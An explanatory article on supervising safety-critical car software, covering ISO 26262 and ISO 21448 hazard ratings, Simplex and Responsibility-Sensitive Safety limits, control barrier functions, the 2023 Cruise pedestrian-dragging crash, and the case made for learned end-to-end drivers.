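# AI supervision of safety-critical car software: whether it can be justified and who should be responsible for oversight

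## What supervision means in a car, and what the safety standards ask for

Cars rely on software to detect what is on the road, steer and brake. Some of that software now uses machine learning, which means engineers fitted its behaviour to data instead of writing it as rules. Because its mistakes can kill people, manufacturers often add a supervisor, which is anything that checks another function while the car is running and can veto, change or replace its output. The supervisor may be conventional code that enforces a physical limit, a human driver, or another AI system. Engineers and regulators disagree about whether an AI system is fit for that role and who should be responsible for the result.

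A car is travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway. Its driving model, the learned system that proposes the path, steering and braking, outputs a plan to continue. A second system signals for hard braking because it has detected an object ahead. Braking will help only if it starts within the next half second, during which the car covers about 17 metres. If the object is a stopped lorry, continuing may kill the people in the car, but if it is only a road sign, braking hard endangers anyone driving behind. A driver cannot notice the disagreement, judge it and act in half a second, so software has to choose between the two.

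Conflicts of this kind predate machine learning in cars. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, a study for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) examined what happens when a brake controller receives requests to increase and decrease braking at once. They listed two hazards of resolving the conflict badly: the car could brake when it should not, or brake too little.

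### Two readings of "AI supervision"

"AI supervision" can mean AI that supervises other software. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) describes machine-learning systems that predict and detect faults in a vehicle's electronics, and others that monitor its internal network for intruders. One of the intrusion detectors, INDRA, learns to reproduce normal network messages and raises an alarm when it cannot reproduce what it receives. Its detection rate exceeded 80% for many kinds of attack, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. Those rates are useful for an alarm but would be poor for a supervisor with authority over the brakes, where a false alarm is itself dangerous. The paper also points out that rare failures are scarce in training data, that large models may miss their deadlines, and that a wrong prediction can lead directly to hazardous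 behaviour.

The phrase "AI supervision" can equally mean supervision of AI, for example by a driver who watches the road or an authority that can withdraw a model from use. Both meanings apply here. If the second system in the motorway example is a learned one, it supervises the driving model, and something or someone has to supervise it in turn.

Oversight can come from the vehicle's software, a person, or an organisation or public authority. In *Closing the gaps*, a report on the regulation of automated driving, Burton and McDermid (2023) instead group the technology and its human users in one layer, the companies that design, operate and maintain the system in a second, and regulation and governance in a third. They argue that technical measures alone cannot reduce the remaining risk of such complex systems to a tolerable level. The timescales support this argument. Only software can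 act within the half second, but a company decided beforehand which system would prevail, and an authority may have decided whether a car built that way could go on sale.

### What the automation does and what the driver does

Ranjbar and colleagues break automated driving into a chain of software modules that process raw sensor data, recognise and track objects, locate the vehicle, predict what other road users will do, plan a path and convert the path into steering, acceleration and braking. Machine learning may supply one or more of these modules, or a single end-to-end model may cover the whole chain, from sensor input to path or control output. A modular system produces intermediate results that a supervising function can check, such as a list of detected pedestrians, while an end-to-end model may offer little besides the path itself. Burton and McDermid limited their proposals to machine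 learning for specific tasks and excluded end-to-end systems, arguing that these need much more research and public debate.

The industry grades driving automation by how much the system does, regardless of how engineers built it, on six levels from 0 to 5 defined by the engineering society SAE International. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) reproduces the levels in its standard ISO 21448 as a table of who does what. Level 2 is driver assistance. The system steers and controls speed, but the human remains the driver, watches the road and must step in when something goes wrong. At Level 3 the system also watches the road, and a user must be ready to take over. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures, for instance by stopping the car, but only within set conditions. Level 5 has no such limits. A system at Level 3 or above is usually called an automated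 driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task, within its conditions, without a human watching the road. Razdan, Malayjerdi and colleagues observe in a textbook on autonomous systems that the levels have become a shorthand for what people may expect of a car and a subject of legal battles.

The driver of a Level 2 car is thus an unreliable supervisor of the automation. ISO classes a Level 2 driver falling asleep as reasonably foreseeable misuse, which engineers have to plan for. In one of its examples, the car also supervises the driver, using a camera that monitors attention. Harm can then occur only if the system steers wrongly while the driver is inattentive and conditions prevent the camera from detecting it.

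### How engineers rate a hazard

ISO 26262 is the main standard for functional safety, which means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. What counts as "unreasonable" is a social judgement, and a car that conforms to the standard still carries some risk. Engineers applying the standard carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment early in development, before they settle the details of the design. The example below follows these steps for unintended full braking on a motorway. Its class values are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to defend each of them for its own vehicle.

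The engineers start by naming the hazard, often by checking each function of the vehicle against a set of guide words. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026), which covers a driverless vehicle for depots, used "loss of function", "more than intended", "less than intended" and "intermittent". The hazard here is braking more than intended. The engineers then place it in a driving situation, since the same malfunction matters far less in a car park. Becker and colleagues worked through 201 situations for their braking system. In the one used here, the car is moving at 120 km/h on a dry road in heavy traffic, with another vehicle close behind.

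Three ratings follow.

- **Severity** runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, fatal injuries or injuries that the victim may not survive. A collision from behind at motorway speed can kill, so the rating is S3.
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and expresses how often a car is in the situation, whether or not anything malfunctions. Motorway traffic is an everyday matter for many drivers, which gives E4. For many situations engineers can take the value from published tables, such as those of the German carmakers' association, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains.
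- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3 and expresses whether the people involved, including those outside the car, could still avoid the harm. The driver of the braking car can do little against full braking, and the driver behind has very little time. That gives C3.

The three classes together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (least strict) to D (most strict). The table below gives the ratings for hazards of severity S3, as Becker and colleagues reproduce them from the standard. QM, for "quality management", means that a company's ordinary quality processes are enough and no ASIL applies.

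| Exposure | C1: simply controllable | C2: normally controllable | C3: difficult to control or uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: very low | QM | QM | A |
| E2: low | QM | A | B |
| E3: medium | A | B | C |
| E4: high | B | C | D |

Unintended full braking on a motorway is rated ASIL D. Adding up the three numbers is a shortcut to the same rating. A sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A hazard gets no ASIL if the sum is lower or if any of the three numbers is zero.

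Becker and colleagues also rated unintended deceleration ASIL D. Only the combination of S3, E4 and C3 yields a D, so at least one of their driving situations must have received the top class on every scale. They rated insufficient deceleration D as well, so a supervisor that brakes in every uncertain case would reduce one ASIL D hazard by adding to another. Limiting how hard the supervisor may brake can help, because if drivers behind can normally cope with the deceleration, controllability falls to C2 and the rating for unintended deceleration falls to C. However, the limit also leaves the supervisor with less braking available when the obstacle is real.

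An ASIL governs how strictly engineers must work. Depending on the level, the standard recommends or requires particular methods of analysis and development (*A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles*, 2026). For every hazardous event rated above QM, engineers also write a safety goal, from which they derive all further safety requirements (*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*, 2020). In the braking study, the goal was to "prevent unintended vehicle deceleration under all vehicle operating conditions". Engineers may split a demanding requirement between two sufficiently independent channels, which is one reason supervisors appeal to them.

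Applying the matrix takes a good deal of judgement. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) notes that ISO 26262 contains no truly objective rating method and leaves the classification to the skill of experts. When Becker and colleagues rated unintended acceleration in fast, heavy traffic, one analyst chose C2 and another C3, and they never agreed. That difference can change the result by a whole level. Automation adds to the problem. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives the failure of a front- or rear-view camera as an example of ASIL B, and predicts that some systems will move to higher levels as human drivers become less available to intervene. A camera that feeds a driving model with nobody watching the road is a plausible candidate for a higher level.

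### When nothing has broken

All of this assumes a malfunction. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), the part of ISO 26262 that contains the rating procedure, explicitly excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when it is working as designed. The omission is tolerable for a steering motor, but performance is most of the safety problem for a component that has to recognise pedestrians.

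Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian because the camera system did not recognise them. If the camera's software crashed, that is a malfunction, which ISO 26262 covers. But the detector may also miss a person when the camera, the processor and the program are all working properly. *PCICF* (2025), a study of pedestrian crossings, takes an example of this from ISO 21448: a detector ignores somebody on a skateboard because they are moving faster than the pedestrians in its training data.

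The second case falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, means freedom from unreasonable risk when the function has not failed but is not good enough. The standard's introduction singles out machine learning as an area where such problems are relevant, and the accompanying overview of standards assigns the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448. It also states that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and deals with deviations from it.

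In SOTIF's account, harm starts with a *functional insufficiency*, a weakness in a system's specification or technical performance. The weakness causes no hazardous behavior until a *triggering condition*, a specific feature of the situation, activates it. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign look like a vehicle.

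*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) applies the same scheme to a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle. The functional insufficiency is that the car cannot predict what the hidden pedestrian will do. This stems from a gap in the specification, which did not state that some areas are hidden from the sensors and that people may be standing in them. The triggering condition is the presence of a pedestrian in such an area. To fix the problem, the training data must include labelled examples of hidden areas. ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, covers requirements of this kind.

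The boundary between the standards is not always clear. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts sensor faults by root cause, assigning a firmware crash to ISO 26262 and dirt on a radar cover to ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets in moisture involves both standards, and a sensor that drifts out of calibration with age could fall under either. ISO has marked both for revision.

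The distinction determines what a supervisor must be able to do. Simple checks can detect that a camera has stopped sending images or that a processor has frozen, but not that a working detector has missed a pedestrian. To catch that error, a supervisor needs its own information about the road, from another sensor or another way of interpreting the scene, and it may then have insufficiencies too.

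Engineers also measure success differently under SOTIF. They borrow the classes for severity, exposure and controllability from ISO 26262, according to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), but they then set acceptance criteria, such as an upper limit on the crash rate for each class of severity. Such a limit can be broken down by situation:

P(hazardous behaviour in the situation) = P(situation) × P(hazardous behaviour, given the situation)

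As an invented example, suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in every 10,000 km of driving, and the manufacturer will accept one failure to brake in 100 million km. The car may then fail to brake in at most one of every 10,000 such encounters. Engineers can use this limit to set limits for individual components. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), for instance, caps the share of wrong detections among those that a laser-based detector accepts, and tests whether a cap that holds under one condition also holds under another.

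The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are hard to get because nobody can state the probability of a situation nobody has thought of. Burton and McDermid object that ISO 21448 gives no guidance on setting a numerical criterion for when few enough unknown triggering conditions remain. They expect that complex systems will always have some.

### The safety case

Manufacturers can combine all this material in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For an emergency brake, the claim might be that the car brakes in time for pedestrians in daylight, on town roads, at up to 50 km/h. The evidence would include the hazard ratings, test results and records from the road. The argument has to connect this evidence to the claim, for example by showing that the pedestrians in the tests resemble those the car will meet. Some published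 safety cases cover machine-learning components. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) cites one for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake.

Burton and McDermid use "assurance uncertainty" to mean doubt about a safety case's evidence, its reasoning, or whether its claim was the right one to make. An argument that was sound when the car was sold can also become unsound as the software, the traffic or the public's tolerance of risk changes. Adding a supervisor lengthens the argument, because the manufacturer must then show that the supervisor intervenes when it should, doesn't intervene when it shouldn't, and doesn't share the weaknesses of the system it checks.

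People who accept all these definitions still disagree about what the argument should rest on. Some would base it on a fixed protection layer, conventional software that enforces stated physical limits such as a minimum following distance. Others would rely on a machine-learned driving system capable enough to need little correction, on an AI supervisor confined within fixed limits, or on a person who keeps watch. They disagree on five points: which function has final authority when many share a vehicle, whether a supervisor fails at the same moments as the system it checks, whether machine-learning components can satisfy the automotive standards, how much evidence would justify the risk, and who should be responsible for oversight.

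## The case for letting fixed, physics-based protection carry safety

Engineers can check a fixed protection layer more thoroughly than they can check a driving model. The model may have millions or billions of fitted parameters, and no engineer can work out what it will do for every image its cameras might deliver. A rule for keeping a minimum distance from the car ahead can be written in a line of algebra, so engineers can specify it completely, review all of its code and, with some effort, prove that the code follows the specification. Supporters of this view would give the rule authority over the brakes and build the safety case on it. The driving model would still have to be good enough to make interventions rare, but nobody would have to prove that it never errs.

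The same reasoning applies to anything too complex to verify, including people. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a hospital pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. Similarly, in aviation, engineers certify an autopilot to the strictest software level, but the flight guidance system that sends it steering commands is so complex that they can certify it only two levels lower. Flight control as a whole still has to meet the strictest level.

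A manufacturer could instead install a second complex driving system beside the first. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, point out that duplication may keep the car running when one system breaks, but makes neither system easier to verify. If the two differ in design, they can also disagree, so engineers need a way to choose between them. A small checker makes that choice easier to defend, because it overrides the driving model whenever the car is about to cross a stated limit. The manufacturer may then be able to develop the driving model to a lower ASIL.

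### Two controllers and a switch

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published the best-known version of this idea, called Simplex, in 2001 under the title "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". A dissertation from his group (Crenshaw, 2008) describes Simplex as an architecture that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides based on Sha's own, shows three parts: a complex subsystem that performs better but is less reliable, a simple subsystem that performs worse but is highly reliable, and the logic that checks for safety and switches between them.

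Sha explains the principle with a program that sorts lists. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a much faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but prevent it from adding, deleting or changing any. When it finishes, a short check runs through the list once to confirm that the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, and it would still be correct if a person did the fast sorting.

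Driving is harder because there is no quick test of whether a steering command is correct. Simplex therefore checks the state the command would lead to. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, the command goes through, even if nobody can say whether it was a good one. If recovery might be impossible, the switch rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

If a driving model keeps accelerating towards a slower lorry, the switch calculates where the car will be and how fast it will be going a fraction of a second ahead. The model keeps control as long as plain braking from there would avoid a collision. At the first command that would make braking too late, the simple controller brakes instead. The guarantee is narrow, since a model that drives to the wrong town or changes lanes every few seconds could pass every check.

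The Boeing 777 uses this principle. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify for such a design. Faults in the complex component must not be able to corrupt the simple one, the simple component must run on time, and it must work correctly under all the faults the engineers have assumed. In a car, the first property would rule out a driving model that can overwrite the checker's memory. The second matters when a large model and a small checker compete for the same processor.

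### A precedent in engine control

Carmakers adopted layered monitoring well before they used machine-learned driving models. When electronics replaced the cable between the accelerator pedal and the throttle, a software error could make an engine deliver power the driver had not requested. Audi, BMW, Porsche, VW and Daimler compared their methods for monitoring petrol and diesel engines, found them nearly the same and agreed on a standard, according to *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), an article on an engineering blog.

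The standard has three levels. The first is the ordinary engine control software. The second uses a simpler calculation to work out how much torque the pedal position permits, and intervenes if the engine's estimated torque is higher. The third checks the processor itself. A separate monitoring module sends it test questions and can cut power to the throttle if the answers are wrong or late.

This precedent supports the fixed-protection view, but it concerns an easier problem. The engine monitor can infer the driver's intent from the pedal, and in uncertain cases it can reduce power, which usually leaves the driver able to steer and brake. In a driverless car, the supervisor of a driving model has no pedal input, so it has to compare the model's plan with the road. There may also be no action that is safe in every situation.

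### Deriving a safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is the most developed set of physical limits for automated cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology. RSS aims for a car that never causes a crash and that allows for reasonable mistakes by others. It does not promise that the car will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot prevent them from hitting it. RSS turns the legal duty of care into five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take right of way that others have not given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

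The first rule leads to a formula with four terms. It applies when one car follows another in the same lane and the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The follower needs time to respond, and in the worst case it is still accelerating during that time.

1. During the response time, the follower covers its speed multiplied by that time.
2. Acceleration adds half the acceleration multiplied by the square of the response time.
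3. The follower then brakes to a stop, which takes the square of its speed after the response time, divided by twice its braking rate.
4. Meanwhile the leader travels the square of its own speed divided by twice its braking rate. This distance is subtracted because the leader's stopping point is that much further along the road.

In symbols, the minimum distance is:

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2·b) − u² / (2·B)

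Here v is the follower's speed, u the leader's speed, ρ the response time and a the follower's maximum acceleration during that time. The follower must brake at a rate of at least b, and the formula assumes that the leader brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. If the follower is slower at first, the gap may grow for a while. After the speeds match, the follower is faster because it brakes less hard, so the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped.

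Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The follower has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at 2 m/s². It commits to braking at 4 m/s² after that, and the leader may brake at 8 m/s². The four terms are 15 m, 0.25 m, about 120 m and about 56 m, so the minimum distance is 15 + 0.25 + 120 − 56, or about 79 m. If the follower commits to braking at 8 m/s² instead, the third term falls to about 60 m and the minimum distance to about 19 m.

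| Follower's committed braking | Leader's assumed maximum braking | Response time | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 79 m |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 19 m |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 1.0 s | 39 m |
| 4 m/s² | no limit | 0.5 s | 135 m |

Every row uses the same physics and the same car speeds. The distances differ by a factor of seven because someone chose different values for braking and response time. In the last row, the following car assumes the car ahead could stop instantly, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that normal traffic could not flow under that assumption.

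If the assumed braking limit is too low, a car can obey the rule and still crash. The follower in the second row is 19 m behind a leader that it assumes will brake at no more than 8 m/s². If the leader has better tyres and brakes at 9 m/s², the follower will hit it at a closing speed of about 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the following car cannot know how well the leader's brakes work, and they propose that regulators set reasonable values. The formula in such a layer is physics-based, but choosing the numbers in it is a policy decision about how much risk is acceptable.

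When the distance becomes unsafe, RSS requires the follower to keep its acceleration within the limit during the response time and then brake at the committed rate or harder until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, once the values are fixed, a car obeying this rule never hits the one in front, provided that the leader neither brakes harder than assumed nor reverses. They divide the drive into stretches that each begin in a safe situation and show that no collision can occur within any stretch. The rule also works with many cars at once, because the software can calculate a separate acceleration limit for each nearby car and apply the strictest.

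*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) went further by building formal models of RSS, with safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other in one lane. It treats the two cases separately, on the assumption that a car must stop completely and change gear to move from one to the other. Approaching cars must both brake, so the formula adds their stopping distances. With the same response time and acceleration as above, two cars that each travel at 20 m/s and brake at 4 m/s² need about 131 m between them.

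Work of this kind is the strongest evidence for the fixed-protection view, because no comparable proof exists for a large driving model on public roads. However, the proof covers the rule and assumes that the measured positions and speeds of other road users are correct. If the sensors report a wrong distance, the checker will apply the rule to that distance.

### Correcting a command

Simplex replaces one controller with another, which passengers may experience as sudden braking. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive while the car is safe and zero at the limit, such as the actual gap minus the required gap. The supervisor accepts only commands that satisfy one inequality:

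dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The left side is the rate at which the safety margin changes, and α is a positive constant the engineers choose. A large margin may shrink quickly, but the permitted rate of shrinking approaches zero as the margin does, so a margin that starts positive never becomes negative while the inequality holds. If the driving model's command violates the inequality, the supervisor typically substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

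In an invented example, a car travels at 30 m/s, 64 m behind another moving at a steady 25 m/s. The required gap is two seconds of travel, or 60 m, so h is 4 m. With α at 0.5 per second, h may shrink by at most 2 m each second. If the driving model plans to hold its speed, h will shrink by 5 m each second. Braking at 1.5 m/s² reduces the required gap by 3 m each second, which slows the loss to the permitted 2 m. The supervisor therefore applies that mild braking and leaves the steering alone.

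The mathematical guarantee holds only if some available command always satisfies the inequality. There may be no such command on ice, or when the car ahead brakes harder than the engineers assumed. So control barrier functions depend on the same kind of assumptions as RSS, although they usually intervene more gently.

### Whether cautious limits leave a usable car

Critics argue that limits strict enough to be safe will make a car undrivable. A gap of 79 m at 108 km/h is 2.6 seconds of travel. On a busy motorway other drivers will move into it, and each may leave the automated car too close to the vehicle in front again, so it keeps braking and falling back. This is also a hazard to the traffic behind it.

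Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated this objection and made usefulness one of the three aims of RSS. For instance, they reject a rule that would let a car change lanes only if no other road user had to adjust, because a car obeying it would block traffic in most societies. They also note that an automated car can keep shorter distances because it usually responds faster than a human driver and can brake more effectively, and that the values in RSS can change with the weather.

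This answer works only in part. Committing to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4 shortens the gap by 60 m, but the car must then be ready to brake that hard whenever the leader does. That rate is close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road and more than many can deliver on a wet one. Braking that hard also gives the driver behind less time. Under RSS, the rear car is responsible for a rear-end collision, but that rule does not protect the people in either car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that an added duty to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind could conflict with the duty to brake for a car in front, and their method of treating each nearby car separately would no longer work.

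False alarms add to the problem. Törngren and colleagues warn that a supervisor with simpler, more defensive perception might catch some of the main system's mistakes but could also react to things that aren't there. In August 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise recalled 1,194 driving systems because they could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, according to *Safety Recall NHTSA · 24E067000 Reported August 9, 2024* (2024).

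The objection therefore limits how strict a fixed layer can be, but it does not defeat the case for having one. A layer with moderate limits could still prevent the driving model's worst errors. It would leave more of the everyday risk to the model, however, and the manufacturer could no longer claim that the fixed layer alone keeps the car safe.

### When no safe state is available

A more serious difficulty is what the simple controller does after it takes over. Simplex works if that controller can always bring the system to an acceptable state. Designers of automated cars call that state a "minimal risk condition" and the way to reach it a fallback manoeuvre. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the SAE definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal. Törngren and colleagues note that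 simply stopping could be very dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway or in a tunnel.

Cruise used a graded scheme for malfunctions, which Cruise (2024) disclosed in a filing with a Californian regulator.

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault that needs servicing | Continues for the rest of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Completes its trip, under stricter limits if needed, and returns for repair |
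| 3 | Fault that puts driving performance at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the roadside |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving function | Uses a backup to slow gradually and steer clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving function | Stops quickly in its lane |

The scheme shows the trade-off that any fixed fallback has to make. Stopping in lane requires very little information about the surroundings but may leave the car in live traffic. Pulling over gets the car out of the way, but doing it safely requires information about what is around and beneath the car.

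### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h without braking and threw her in front of the taxi. The taxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, at about 30 km/h, and one of its front wheels ran over her. The taxi stopped, moved off within a tenth of a second and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

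Cruise's filing includes an analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it hired, which traced the second movement to an error in locating the impact. The collision software inferred where an impact had occurred from the positions of tracked objects just before it. At that moment, the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but for a side impact the software selected a milder response, stopping in the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but the software did not accept the position because of a labelling error in its map, so the car drove on.

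Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software did not recognise them as a person. The car stopped only because her body resisted its motion and caused wheel slip, which put the car into one of the degraded states. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. In ISO 21448 terms, this was a functional insufficiency. The fallback logic performed the manoeuvre its designers had prescribed for a side impact, and this caused further injury because the impact had been frontal.

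Supporters of fixed protection can reply that Cruise had chosen a bad rule. A better one would keep the car still after any contact with a possible person until somebody had checked. Cruise's software already treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian when choosing its response, so this rule would not have required it to recognise the pedestrian. Koopman recommends that a car stay still after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, and that it wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already dragging her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

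Cruise accepted that the manoeuvre was a defect. It recalled 950 driving systems in November 2023, and NHTSA quotes the company as saying that its cars might pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary". Cruise says it also updated the software. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, the company explained that the manoeuvre was meant to minimise safety risks and other disruption after a collision. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier incidents, in which stranded robotaxis had blocked traffic, may have encouraged such choices. Remaining stationary is easy to defend on a city street with a 40 km/h limit, but in the fast lane of a motorway it could lead to a second, worse crash.

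The crash is also evidence for fixed limits. The taxi kept accelerating while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a learned model had correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman objects that accelerating towards someone in a crosswalk appears to break a Californian traffic rule that requires drivers to slow down or take other necessary care. A fixed limit on acceleration towards a pedestrian would have left the taxi slower and further away when the Nissan hit her.

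Accounts differ on whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Cruise called the impact unavoidable, while Exponent wrote more cautiously that it "may not have been avoidable". Koopman, using figures from Exponent's report, concludes that the taxi would have missed her if it had begun braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The taxi sent its first braking command about half a second after she entered the lane.

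Cruise's handling of the aftermath did further damage. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day, yet its staff did not mention it to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. They played, or tried to play, a video that showed it, but connection problems probably interfered. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. On 24 October the department suspended the company's driverless permits. The chief executive later resigned, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce.

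### What a more capable fallback costs

Törngren and colleagues give the supervisor more capabilities because no single state is safe in every situation. Their design extends Simplex with a second channel that has its own sensors, a simplified model of the surroundings and several possible manoeuvres, including an emergency stop and a move to the side of the road. The channel always keeps its plans ready so that it can take over immediately. Its algorithms should be predictable and based on explicit models, which keeps them open to inspection.

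The supervisor in this design uses two sets of limits. One covers the main system's internal state, such as an error report or a difference between the car's planned and actual paths. The other covers the traffic situation, such as driving too close to the car ahead. Because engineers cannot list every dangerous situation in advance, the supervisor also estimates the risk over the next few seconds and triggers a safety manoeuvre if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

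Each addition makes the supervisor more useful but harder to verify. A following-distance rule needs only a few measurements, but a supervisor that chooses between stopping and pulling over has to detect people, read the road layout and predict what others will do, which are tasks for which manufacturers turned to machine learning. Törngren and colleagues report that formulating limits to cover all relevant hazards was a major difficulty, though they expect it to be easier where operating conditions are tightly controlled. The case for relying on fixed protection for safety is therefore strongest for vehicles such as slow depot shuttles, which can stop almost anywhere without endangering anyone, and much weaker for a car on a motorway.

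## The case for letting a capable learned driver carry safety

When stopping is dangerous, a car needs a good understanding of the traffic around it. Companies that build end-to-end models put most of their effort into that understanding. They want a learned driver that stays out of danger by itself and leaves little for other software to correct. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (August 2026) names Tesla, Wayve (which supplies driving software to carmakers) and Waabi (which develops self-driving trucks) as three such companies.

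### Why more rules may not help

In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, describes a large puddle on a two-way road. A rule to stay out of the oncoming lane conflicts with a rule to avoid puddles. The right choice depends on whether a vehicle is coming and whether the car can see far enough to know. Engineers would have to write every further rule to account for all the others.

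Some driving choices have no correct answer that engineers could write down. A car approaching an obstacle can brake early and gently or late and hard, and what passengers want changes with speed and situation. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) reports that Tesla once used separate, explicit modules because they were easier to debug, but found human preferences too hard to put into code.

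These examples are evidence against writing a whole driver as rules, but weaker evidence against writing a small protective layer that way. Such a layer can ignore the puddle and keep the car out of the oncoming lane unless the car has a clear view.

The builders also object to hand-designed interfaces between modules. A perception module typically passes the planner a list of objects with their positions and speeds, and anything left off the list never reaches the planner. In one of Elluswamy's videos, a Tesla waits for chickens to cross the road, and in another it backs up and drives around geese that are standing still. He argues that the cue is how the birds move their legs, which no engineer would have included in the list. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the competing robotaxi company Waymo, accepts much of this. He says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems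 are more similar than people think* that no fixed set of variables is enough for good driving. Waymo's software therefore learns what to record about each object.

A learned driver can also anticipate danger. In one clip, a Tesla on a motorway began braking at roughly 4 m/s² when a car ahead started to spin, before that car hit the barrier and bounced back towards the Tesla's lane. A following-distance rule would not have reacted until the other car was in the way. Because the company chose the clip, it doesn't show how often the learned driver reacts this early.

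Adding fixed limits to a learned driver can create new conflicts. For example, a driving model might accelerate into a gap on a motorway because it predicts that the car behind will make room. If a following-distance rule triggers the brakes halfway through the merge, the car may end up slow and across two lanes, a position that neither system would have produced alone. In the Sequoia Capital interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive Alex Kendall says that hybrids of rules and learning often get "the worst of both worlds" or add cost and complexity, but he offers no figures.

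### When a supervisor intervenes too often

In a presentation in *Driving Change*, Wayve vice president Fabris (2025) sums up the company's approach to safety as "high precision high recall". For a supervisor, precision is the share of its interventions that were necessary, and recall is the share of real dangers in which it intervened.

An invented example shows why precision matters. A driving model makes a dangerous mistake once every 100,000 km. Its supervisor catches 99% of these mistakes but also brakes for no reason once every 10,000 km. Over a million kilometres, the supervisor prevents about 10 accidents and brakes needlessly 100 times, so its precision is only about 9%. If more than one in ten of the needless stops causes a crash as bad as those it prevents, the supervisor does more harm than good.

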